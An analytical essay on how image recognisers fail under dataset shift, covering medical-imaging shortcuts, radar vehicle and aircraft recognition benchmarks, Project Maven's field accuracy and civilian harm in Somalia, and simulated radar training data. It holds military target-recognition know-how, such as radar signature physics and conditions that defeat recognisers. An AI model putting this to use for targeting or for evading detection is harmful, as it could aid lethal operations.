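Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so about 91% of the pneumonia images in the pool came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image has an AUC of 0.861. The pneumonia model trained on the pool could have learned something close to this rule, because a second network identified the hospital from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time. The pneumonia model's AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, where knowing the hospital doesn't help.

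To test this explanation, the researchers drew new datasets with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, always with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. When the rate was 9% at one and 1% at the other, the AUC rose on the pooled test data but not in Indiana.

The Indiana data included only 39 pneumonia images, so the 0.815 is uncertain (95% interval 0.745 to 0.885). Models trained at a single hospital also did about as well in Indiana as on their own test data. But the experiment with altered pneumonia rates is strong evidence that the pooled model used the hospital as a shortcut.

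*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in models that detect COVID-19. The models were accurate on X-rays from familiar sources and poor on others, because they could use differences between machines or in how patients were positioned. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) still lists scanner artefacts, hospital markers and patient demographics as likely shortcuts. A military collection would have the same flaw if most of its tank images came from a test range and most of its civilian lorry images came from public roads. Radar images can also contain shortcuts.

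The best-known military example is probably fictional. In the usual version, an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. It seems to work perfectly, but then someone notices that all the tank pictures were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects decades of retellings, reports no primary source for the story. Versions differ on whether the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud, and on whether the network had learned the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed. In some, the task was to tell American tanks from Russian ones. The essay suggests that the story grew out of a question Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. *Detecting Tanks*, another attempt to trace the story, quotes an early printed version that also gives no source.

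A related story, about a program that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture, does have a source, but the researchers had trained a bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would notice. According to the tank essay, the tank story exaggerates the risk of biased data. That may be true, but the pneumonia study is a better example either way, because it describes a real case and reports numbers.

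### Equal scores, different models

Suppose a recogniser takes two measurements of a vehicle, $x_1$ for the shape of its hull and $x_2$ for its contrast with the road, and computes the weighted sum $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. If the two measurements are always equal in the collected data, only $w_1 + w_2$ affects the result. Models with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) therefore give the same results on every training and test image. On a new road surface, $x_2$ changes and $x_1$ does not, so the three models give different results.

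D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good test scores. Which model it returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements of training such as the starting weights. In an underspecified problem, reliable and unreliable features work equally well in training, so chance can decide which ones the model uses. By contrast, if a shortcut improves the test score, training will tend to favour it whatever the seed. An example is a doctor's ink mark around a suspicious mole, which helps a model predict the diagnosis in the collected data.

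D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The small differences in ordinary test score did not predict which models would be more accurate on the pixelated images. Pretraining on a much larger collection of images did not eliminate this variation. Thirty models adapted from one such network had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on the ordinary test set and 1.9 points on images with very low contrast.

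The effect is sometimes small. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation for the first group was 0.2 points. But the team also found the effect in a medical system meant for real use. They trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the seed of the last training stage, and the results varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. A military unit that receives a retrained recogniser with an unchanged test score therefore can't assume that its performance on a new sensor is also unchanged.

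### Confidence outside the training data

Training gives little reason to expect a model's confidence to drop on unfamiliar images. The loss directly constrains the model's probabilities only on the training images, and softmax divides the full probability among the known classes even when an object belongs to none of them. If an unfamiliar image produces one score well above the rest, the model's confidence is high. The missile program in the Air Force test fits this pattern.

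The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a number $T$ before the softmax step. With $T = 2$, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.67. Developers choose $T$ to make confidence match accuracy on held-out data, but these data normally come from the same source as the training data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared many such methods under dataset shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and found that temperature scaling often fails even under moderate shift.

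Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, repeated the exercise for overhead imagery. They took 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and fitted a simple classifier to each one's output on clear images. Then they added simulated cloud. Mean accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the third of five cloud levels and 15% at the heaviest. The average calibration error was below 0.04 on clear images, but under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, nearly always because the models were overconfident.

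The classifier's confidence scores stayed high for scenes under complete cloud cover, even though it could not be expected to label them correctly. A rule that sent low-confidence images to a person would have sent almost none of these scenes. Temperature scaling and averaging several classifiers did not fix the calibration. A more complex classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. The clouds were artificial, so the exact figures may not carry over to real weather.

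Results on ordinary photographs are more encouraging. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks with three older ones. In all six, shift tended to raise confidence relative to accuracy. The older networks tended to be overconfident already and became more so, but the newer ones started out underconfident, so shift partly corrected them. On ImageNetV2, the calibration error rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older networks and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones.

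Recalibration can remove this safety margin. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error of ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, from 0.094 to 0.016 on familiar images. But under the most severe distortions, it made the error of EVA, another newer network, 0.034 higher than it was without correction. Hekler and colleagues also found that the advantage of newer networks did not carry over to four sets of medical images. The satellite results are more relevant to identification from the air.

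### What pretraining has changed

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. Standard models did much worse after the shift in all ten, as these three examples illustrate.

| Dataset and task | Shift | Measure | Without shift | With shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, animal species | New cameras | F1 score, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
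| Camelyon17, tumour tissue | New hospital | Accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| FMoW, land use from satellites | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region (%) | 48.6 | 32.3 |

The F1 score combines precision with the detection rate. For the satellite images, both figures come from testing on the later years, but the model with the higher score had also trained on some images from those years, so the loss is due to the shift and not to harder images. Three training methods designed to cope with shift mostly did no better than ordinary training. However, Koh and colleagues chose datasets that showed large losses and left out others where the shift made little difference, such as a set of driving scenes from different places. Their figures show how bad natural shift can be, but they are not typical.

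Developers now often start from large models pretrained on images from the web. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, scored 4.64 on iWildCam, 51.09 on Camelyon17 and 16.32 on FMoW. After fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of the task, it scored 91.12, 95.32 and 72.67. This comparison shows how much the labelled examples added, not how much accuracy the model would keep in a new place. Another model, InstructBLIP, reached only 12.13 on iWildCam even after fine-tuning.

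*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports results on both familiar and unfamiliar data for CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images. Fine-tuning again brought large gains on iWildCam and FMoW, but one established method that did well on familiar data gained less on unfamiliar data. Pretraining has raised performance but has not reliably closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data.

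Some of the apparent progress may be due to leakage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *LAION-C* that recent models score close to the maximum on older tests with blurred or compressed images, but the models may have trained on such images, which are common in web collections. The best models of the time, including Gemini and GPT-4o, had serious difficulty with six new kinds of distortion that Li and colleagues created. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) found that every benchmark they examined had images that also appeared in the large datasets used for pretraining. Military infrared and radar images are presumably much rarer on the web, so good results on public photographs may overstate how much pretraining helps with military images. Even pretraining on closely related images may not help. Lehmann and colleagues found that encoders pretrained on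 satellite or aerial images were no more stable under shift than those pretrained on everyday photographs.

### When the test score predicts performance elsewhere

Test scores still help in choosing a model. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. The points often lay close to a straight line after the percentage scales were stretched at the ends. The line explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% among 162 models on FMoW. Every model lost accuracy on the shifted data, but models that did better on familiar data nearly always did better on shifted data too.

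This result can be reconciled with the experiments on random seeds because Miller and colleagues compared models that differed widely in accuracy, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were almost tied. A buyer can reasonably expect a recogniser with 90% test accuracy to outperform one with 70% under many new conditions. If the two scores are 94.9% and 95.0%, the test gives the buyer little basis for choosing.

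Sometimes a model's accuracy on familiar data predicts little or nothing about its accuracy on new data. On Camelyon17, models that were 95% accurate at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is chance, to 95% at a new one. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model, so random seeds were not the only cause. In the satellite study by Lehmann and colleagues, the ranking of models by accuracy was only partly preserved under moderate cloud, with a rank correlation of 0.39 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Under simulated sensor noise of the same severity, the correlation was 0.05.

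Wrong labels can even reverse the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) describes experiments that added label errors to coloured digits and to a version of FMoW that contained a misleading correlation. Models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data when there were few errors, but with enough errors the models that did best on familiar data did worst after the shift. On FMoW, the usual relation returned when the researchers stopped training before the models had fitted the wrong labels. This matters for military data because people who label vehicles in blurred combat footage are bound to make mistakes.

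## How recognition of vehicles and aircraft changes with conditions

The image of a vehicle depends on its heading, its equipment, the ground and the height of the sensor, while the correct label stays the same. Under the common definition, a change in these conditions is covariate shift. The causes are physical, so developers can predict part of the effect before they collect any images. This is easiest to see with radar.

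### What changes in the image

A radar image records how strongly each small patch of a scene returns the radar's pulses. At a wavelength of about 3 cm, which many military and satellite radars use, smooth metal reflects like a mirror. A flat panel gives a strong echo only when it faces the radar almost squarely. If the panel has width $L$ and the wavelength is $\lambda$, the echo first falls to zero when the panel has turned by an angle $\theta$, where

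$$\sin\theta = \frac{\lambda}{2L}$$

For a panel one metre wide, $\theta$ is about 0.9°. Corners, where surfaces meet at right angles, return pulses over a much wider range of directions. A vehicle has many panels and corners, so bright spots appear and vanish in its image as it turns. *Generalization in deep learning-based aircraft classification for SAR imagery* (Pulella, Sica and colleagues, 2024) shows satellite radar images, taken from two different orbits, of aircraft that stayed in the same parking slots and did not turn. The patterns in the images differ drastically between the two orbits.

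The radar's elevation also affects the image. Let $\alpha$ be the angle at which the radar points below the horizontal. On flat ground, an object of height $h$ casts a radar shadow of length $h/\tan\alpha$. Its top also appears displaced towards the radar by $h\tan\alpha$, because the top is closer to the radar than the base, so its echo returns sooner. For a tank 2.2 m high, these lengths are as follows.

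| Angle below horizontal | Shadow length | Displacement of the top |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 8.2 m | 0.6 m |
| 17° | 7.2 m | 0.7 m |
| 30° | 3.8 m | 1.3 m |
| 45° | 2.2 m | 2.2 m |

Crews also turn turrets, open hatches and strap on fuel drums, which adds or removes corners. The ground contributes to a vehicle's echo too, because the side of the hull and the ground in front of it form a corner. The same tank can therefore look different on wet soil, dry grass and snow.

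A camera records reflected light, so its images vary with the position of the sun, cloud, dust, season and the colour of the ground. In infrared, a tank that has just stopped stands out because of its hot engine and warm tracks, but one that has stood all night may be as warm as the soil at some point in the morning, which makes it hard to see. Radar works in darkness and through cloud, but its images are more sensitive to viewing direction.

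### MSTAR and its high scores

The US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory created the MSTAR dataset in the 1990s for research on automatic target recognition. An airborne radar imaged parked vehicles from all sides at a resolution of about 30 cm. Most of the ten vehicle types are Soviet designs, such as the T-72 tank and the BTR-70 troop carrier, and one is a bulldozer.

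The standard test uses training images taken at 17° and test images taken at 15°, a difference that changes a tank's shadow by only about a metre. Researchers have also defined extended operating conditions, which are meant to be harder. Common versions train at 17° and test at 30°, where the shadow is about half as long, or test on vehicles of a known type with different equipment, such as T-72s with and without external fuel drums.

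Deep networks often score above 95% on MSTAR. Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, argues that these scores are weak evidence of performance in the field, because the dataset makes the task artificially easy. Each image has exactly one labelled vehicle, close to the centre, on a nearly uniform background, and all the images are the same size. In the field, a detection step has to find the vehicle first. It may cut out an image with the vehicle near one edge, half of another truck in it, or no vehicle at all. MSTAR scores do not account for any of these errors.

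Every image in the standard test also shows one of the ten known types, so the test cannot measure how often a system mistakes other vehicles, such as a farmer's pickup, for one of them. Without that false alarm rate, nobody can calculate the system's precision on a road with civilian traffic.

Milligan trained a typical network on seven MSTAR classes, and it reached 93% accuracy. One class was a metal test object, not a vehicle, and the network classified it perfectly. Accuracy was 41% on data that Milligan calls ATRNet-STAR, in which the vehicles were off centre and rotated.

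The size of this drop is uncertain. Milligan writes that the same trained network was used in both tests, but the second results table includes four vehicle types that the first does not. A network cannot predict a class it was not trained on, so either the network or the list of classes must have changed. The ten types in the second table are also those of MSTAR's standard test, so it is unclear where the images came from. Milligan presents the work as preliminary. The paper's explanation of why MSTAR is easy is convincing even without the 41% figure, because anyone can check the properties of the images.

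Milligan also argues that networks may succeed on MSTAR by using position or background instead of the vehicle. This is plausible, because if each type stood on its own patch of ground during collection, the ground would predict the type in both the training and test images. But Milligan does not test it. An obvious test would be to erase the vehicles and check whether a network could identify them from the ground alone. Poor accuracy on off-centre vehicles is weaker evidence, because it could also come from a network that uses only the vehicle but has learned to recognise it mainly in the middle of the image.

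Newer collections allow stricter tests. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* uses a collection of civilian vehicles about 14 times the size of MSTAR's standard training and test sets combined. More importantly, the collection is split by scene, so a network that has learned the ground in the training scenes gains nothing from it in the other scenes.

### Aircraft at a new airport, at a new angle and in snow

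Pulella and colleagues, most of them at the German Aerospace Center, ran the most informative of these experiments. They used 60 images of five airports, recorded by two radar satellites between 2015 and 2019 at resolutions as fine as 23 cm by 58 cm. Experienced analysts marked the aircraft and checked their labels against simulated radar images. The four most common types made up 1,614 of the 2,334 aircraft. The researchers used the other aircraft as examples of "none of these", along with patches of background chosen mainly because they resembled man-made objects.

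The researchers then varied which conditions the training data covered. In the easiest test, they split the images at random, so the training and test data included the same airports, angles and seasons. In the others, they left one airport, one range of angles or the winter images out of the training data. The results below are for recognising the most common type with InceptionV3, a standard image network.

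| Test | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| All five airports, random split | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| Airport not in training | 85.3% | 98.8% |
| One airport, random split | 98.9% | 100% |
| Angles not in training | 66.2% | 98.0% |
| Winter not in training | 52.9% | 96.4% |

A smaller network that the team designed found 100% of the aircraft in the random split at one airport, but only 45% at the new angles and 51% in winter. At the new airport it found 72%.

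Most of these losses occurred because the training examples did not cover the test conditions, not because there were too few examples. The networks trained on 743 aircraft of this type for the new airport, against 617 in the random split, and on 334 for the new angles, against 275. They did worse in both cases despite having more examples. The winter test was the only one with fewer training examples, at 222.

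Nearly all of InceptionV3's additional errors were misses. It raised few false alarms, so precision stayed high, and a user who checked only the reported aircraft would have noticed almost nothing wrong. Overall accuracy in the winter test was also high, at 95.7%, because most of the test patches did not show that type of aircraft, even though the network missed almost half of those that did.

The ground around the aircraft is darker in the summer images, whereas the snow in the winter images is about as bright as the aircraft's tails and fuselages. Pulella and colleagues attribute the loss to this change in background. Their explanation is reasonable, since the airport stayed the same and the angles differed by no more than five degrees. Their result is also better evidence than Milligan's that the ground affects recognition. It doesn't show that the network identified aircraft by the ground,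 because snow may have made their outlines harder to detect.

The random split may also overstate the networks' accuracy. Aircraft often stay in one parking slot, or return to it, so the same type may appear beside the same buildings in both training and test images. As Pulella and colleagues point out, a network could then learn to recognize the slot instead of the aircraft. Part of the drop in accuracy at a new airport would come from losing this shortcut.

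The percentages come from small samples (49 of 74 aircraft at the new angles and 27 of 51 in winter), apparently with the validation and test images counted together. Even if every aircraft were an independent case, the uncertainty would be about ±11 percentage points for the angles and ±14 for winter. The study concludes that viewing geometry matters most, but these figures are too uncertain to establish that it matters more than snow. Averages over all four types are even less stable, because the angle test had only one aircraft of one type and three of another. On that average, InceptionV3 scored 95% at the new angles and 82% in the random split.

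The study is also inconsistent about which airport was left out of training. The text names the largest, which has 31 images, but a table counts only six test images, so the airport left out was probably one of the two with six. If so, the networks lost accuracy at a small airport even though they had trained on the largest.

Pulella and colleagues call generalisation largely unsolved. For now, they recommend narrowing the task to particular aircraft types, sites and viewing angles, and they suggest that simulated images might help widen it later. A military user can narrow the task this way at an airfield that a satellite photographs on a fixed schedule, but doing so is much harder when both the vehicles and the front line are moving.

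### Project Maven in the field

Operations seldom provide the known labels that benchmarks have, so published performance figures from the field are rare and rough. Most concern Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the reporter Katrina Manson, who published a history of the programme that year, illustrates its purpose with the example of five people who watched drone feeds all day and still missed a great deal.

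Google worked on Project Maven first but did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir then developed the map-based display of the Maven Smart System, and the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps improved it through a series of exercises that CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes. People call both the recognition models and the display "Maven", but the accuracy figures are for the models.

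Project Maven sent its first models to an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that they worked badly. The models processed each video frame separately, so the marker around an object flickered as they detected it in one frame and missed it in the next. They also marked far too many things. Analysts soon stopped using the models, and resumed only after the project sent someone to work alongside them and adjust the display. Opinion began to change when a model detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. Manson says the technology remained poor for years afterwards.

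The first Project Maven models detected fewer than 30% of objects in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Intercept that draws on Manson's book. The article does not attribute these figures to Somalia, and they may well come from elsewhere, because the developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country.

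*Point, click, destroy*, a review of the same book, gives a clearer example of shift. The models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines. They had learned to find people against dusty yellow ground, and in the Philippines people walked in front of green jungle.

Manson told Bateman that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. American staff gathered new satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian vehicles heading for Kyiv, and asked technology companies to retrain the models overnight. The retrained models began to find vehicles. This supports the German result, because the models had lacked images from the right conditions. The review of Manson's book adds that the models also had trouble with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. In that case the vehicle itself had changed,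 and the correct label may have changed too, because a wreck is no longer a target.

*NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article that credits Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was still closer to 60%. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to 30%.

No published test supports these numbers. The article does not give the number of images, the false alarm rate or the soldiers' score in snow. The soldiers' 84% therefore can't be fairly compared with the system's 30% in snow, since soldiers may also find a white-covered tank harder to see. The system's fall from 60% to 30% is more informative because it compares the system with itself. The fall is similar to the loss in the German winter test, but the satellites, targets and networks were all different, so the similarity may be partly coincidence.

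The 2024 figures are out of date, since image recognition has improved a great deal and the developers have had years of further data from Ukraine. But the Pentagon does not seem to have published a newer figure. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) still put Maven at roughly 60% in March 2026, which may be the old number repeated. Meanwhile, the military has expanded its use of the Maven Smart System to every US combatant command.

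Moving the models to new sensors has also been difficult. Developers took models that had searched satellite images for tanks and tried to adapt them to recognise Chinese warships from drones. They collected a large new set of ship images, and in demonstrations the models sometimes recognised Chinese destroyers. On small drone boats, however, sea spray on the lens could make a model lose track of a ship. Manson told Bateman in March 2026 that target recognition on these drones had not succeeded. Dataset shift was only part of the reason. The programme also struggled to install the software on different companies' drones and received models late.

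Correctly detecting a vehicle may reveal little about who is inside. During the 2019 raid on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that it was carrying three farm workers home, according to the only survivor. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. If his account is right, the fatal mistake was about the people in the vehicle, and a test on vehicle images would still count the detection as correct.

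### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article, which the monitoring group Airwars published in November 2026, examines whether the arrival of Maven changed how often American strikes harmed civilians in Somalia. Airwars has collected local reports, official statements and other records of alleged US strikes there since 2007. The analysis compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny, which relied on The Intercept's version of the article, not the underlying records. Deaths per strike are calculated from these counts.

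| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

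The change in the share of harmful strikes could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and slightly more than one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true share had stayed the same and the strikes were independent, a difference this large would occur roughly a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes had already changed. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The White House would neither confirm nor deny this (The Intercept, 2020). Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Declared strikes rose from 19 in 2016 to 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019, according to a second article in The Intercept (2020). Looser rules alone could explain both more strikes and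 more deaths per strike.

The dates make the two causes hard to separate. About nine months of the "before" period fell under the looser rules, so the comparison does not isolate the policy change either. Starting the comparison in March 2017 would hold those rules constant, but it would leave only nine months before Maven, with few strikes to count.

Maven could have contributed to deaths without misidentifying anyone. It was meant to find more targets and speed up decisions, and a military that finds more targets may carry out more strikes at the same error rate. It could also have prevented some deaths. The totals are compatible with either effect or both.

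The counts are disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archive page covering the whole campaign, lists 91 to 167 civilian deaths in reports that it rates as fair or that the military has confirmed. The US military has confirmed five deaths. The minimum counts for the two periods total 104, more than the archive's minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so the new analysis presumably includes more reports or grades them differently.

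Shabibi's conclusion is narrower than the headline of the Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, might suggest. She finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and she acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise in civilian deaths. Her conclusion is fair, since the data don't support claims that the technology protected civilians in Somalia or show that it caused their deaths.

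The article includes no reply from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to deterring war and protecting civilians, but did not address the Somalia figures in the remarks that Bot Mutiny reproduces. Palantir was not involved in Maven at the very beginning, as Manson told Hendrix, so a defence of its present system is weak evidence about the models that reached Somalia in 2017.

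A better analysis would compare strikes that relied on a Maven detection with strikes in the same months that did not. Outsiders cannot do this because the number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified. However, a US Central Command official said Maven had helped identify the targets of one group of strikes in Iraq. Airwars reports that local sources counted up to three civilian deaths from these strikes and that the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. The public record does not show whether the software, the people who checked its output or the choice of target was at fault.

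## Why military target data are scarce, and what synthetic data can replace

A military can own a huge amount of data and still have almost none for a particular task, as Project Maven's developers found when they suddenly needed images of tanks in Ukraine. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), a UNIDIR primer, describes the problem as less a lack of data than a lack of high-quality labelled data. Synthetic data, which come from simulation or a generative model instead of measurement, can fill some of the gaps. How much they can replace depends partly on why the measured data are missing.

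### Why measured data are missing

An army may have only a few of its opponent's vehicles to photograph, and the opponent has good reason to hide its newest models. Common vehicles are easier to find, but images of them don't cover every condition that matters. Deng points out that militaries build and fly drones to carry out missions, not to collect training data. A drone that always flies high records only steep views, which may be nearly useless for training the recogniser on a drone that flies low.

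Radar images are especially scarce. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that they cost considerably more to collect than optical images and usually need an expert to label them. Even experts overlook or mislabel objects with faint echoes, objects partly hidden by others, and types that look alike. Labelling takes almost no effort only in a staged collection such as MSTAR, where the crew knows which vehicle it placed at the site.

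Armed forces may be unable to use data that already exist. *Bytes and Battles* (2024), by Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément for the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes how data are spread among a country's services, allies and contractors during operations. A contractor may refuse to hand over proprietary data. The partners also process data to different standards and classify and encrypt sensitive files differently, so they can struggle to combine even the data they are willing to share. Some armed forces have not managed to digitise the records of their past operations.

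Deng cites a 2020 survey of US defence personnel that suggests how common these problems are. Only 29% of respondents, and 11% of those on active duty, said that more than three-quarters of the data reached the right people. Among civilians, 32% said their organisation had the systems to label data effectively, compared with 13% of those on active duty. These are six-year-old opinions, but they suggest that better sharing would relieve part of the shortage without any new images.

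Even plentiful data from an earlier war may not apply to a new one. Afina and Grand-Clément give the example of a program that learns to classify people who carry weapons as combatants. That rule may be accurate in one region but not in another where civilians customarily carry weapons. This is concept shift, so more footage from the first region would not help, and neither would simulated images if the developers labeled them by the same rule.

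When data are scarce, a deep network is more likely to overfit than underfit. A network with millions of weights can memorise a few hundred images, including their backgrounds, and then do badly on new ones. The two authors, however, warn that a small dataset is likely to produce an underfitted model, one too simple for its task.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a developer wants images of 20 vehicle types from 36 headings, one every 10°, and from 4 elevation angles. The vehicles should appear against 5 backgrounds, in 3 seasons and in 2 states, such as hatches open and hatches closed. The number of combinations is

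$$20 \times 36 \times 4 \times 5 \times 3 \times 2 = 86{,}400$$

With 50 images of each to allow for differences in light, dirt and sensor noise, the developer needs 4.32 million images. Labeling them at ten seconds each would take one analyst 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work.

Public radar collections are much smaller. Zhou and colleagues list 14,557 images for MSTAR and 194,324 for ATRNet-STAR, a Chinese collection of 40 vehicle types that is by far the largest vehicle classification set they cover. The imaginary collection would be 22 times as large as ATRNet-STAR.

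The count includes too few headings for radar. Echoes can change within a single degree of turn, so headings 10° apart leave wide gaps. A heading every half degree would give 720 headings and raise the number of combinations to 1.7 million before any repeats. Each further yes-or-no feature, such as an external fuel drum, doubles the total, so ten of them multiply it by 1,024.

In another respect the count is too high, because a model may not need to see every combination. A random sample of 1,000 images from the original grid would show each vehicle type about 50 times, each heading about 28 times and each background about 200 times, but cover at most 1.2% of the combinations. That could be enough if heading and background affected the image separately, since the model could then combine what it had learned about each.

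In radar images, surface and heading do not act separately, because the strength of the echo between hull and ground depends on both. A developer therefore needs somewhere between a thousand and several million images, and can narrow that range only by testing models on combinations of these factors left out of training.

### Simulating radar images

Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) argue in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* that nobody can measure all these variations and that simulators are the only viable alternative. They work for Scalian DS, a French company that develops radar simulators, and for the French defence ministry. They are right that there are too many variations to measure, but "only" is too strong, since developers can also combine simulated data with a few measured images.

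A simulator needs a 3D model of the vehicle, built from small flat facets, a description of how each surface reflects radar waves, and the radar's position, resolution and noise level. Salsa, one of the company's simulators, traces a dense bundle of rays from the radar's direction as they bounce between the parts of the vehicle and the ground. It treats the bounces like reflections in a mirror, then calculates the wave that the last facet sends back to the radar. The program adds up these waves to form an ideal image, blurs it to the radar's resolution and adds noise. Because the developer chose the vehicle, the image doesn't need to be labelled separately.

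MOCEM, an older simulator from the same company, produces a similar image by a different method. It searches the 3D model for the shapes that dominate a vehicle's echo, mainly plates and corners with two or three sides, and calculates each shape's echo from a formula.

Both programs simplify the physics. More exact simulators exist, but they are too slow to produce tens of thousands of images. They also reproduce only the 3D model, which may lack the dents, fuel drums and side skirts of the vehicle in the field. Deng calls the remaining difference between simulated and real data the "reality gap" and notes that models often learn to exploit small discrepancies. For example, if every simulated T-72 had the same unnaturally sharp echo from one corner, a network could learn to recognise the tank by that echo and then miss real T-72s that lack it. The resulting loss of accuracy on measured images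 is called the domain gap.

### From SAMPLE to MSTAR

Much of the work on the gap between simulated and measured radar images starts from SAMPLE, a public American dataset from 2019. It pairs 1,345 measured images of ten vehicle types with simulated counterparts. A developer can train on the simulated images, test on the measured ones and attribute most of the drop in accuracy to the simulation. In *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (2021), Inkawhich and colleagues trained and tested networks this way, using several combinations of existing methods for helping networks cope with unfamiliar data. The best combinations reached almost 95% accuracy on the measured images.

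Camus and colleagues consider SAMPLE too easy. Its images cover only headings from 10° to 80°, less than a fifth of the circle, and leave out views from straight ahead, the side and the rear, which may be the hardest. It includes only one variant of each vehicle. Its makers also used detailed records of the measured vehicles to match the simulated ones to them, which a military could hardly do for an opponent's tank. In an earlier study, members of the same French team found that accuracy fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable test.

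The researchers made the task more realistic in their 2025 study. They downloaded one ordinary 3D model for each of the ten vehicle types in MSTAR's standard test, gave its surfaces generic materials and did not adjust either to fit the measured images. Each simulator then produced 21,600 images, showing every vehicle at each half degree of heading and at elevation angles of 16°, 17° and 18°. They trained networks in the same way on each simulator's images and tested them on MSTAR's measured images at 15°, which include variants of the T-72 and BMP-2 that the 3D models did not represent.

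| Simulated training images | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| MOCEM | 80.58% |
| Salsa | 86.35% |
| Both | 87.91% |

The 3D models, materials and training method were the same for both simulators, so the difference of almost six percentage points comes from how each program finds and calculates echoes. Earlier studies had each used their own simulator, vehicles and tests, so nobody could compare the simulators themselves.

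The gain from combining them is less certain. The combination identified about 50 more of the 3,203 test images correctly, which the researchers call significant because little room for improvement remained, not because of a statistical test. The combined training set was also twice as large. Their explanation that each simulator partly makes up for the other's errors is plausible, but a fair test would compare the combination with the same number of images from Salsa alone.

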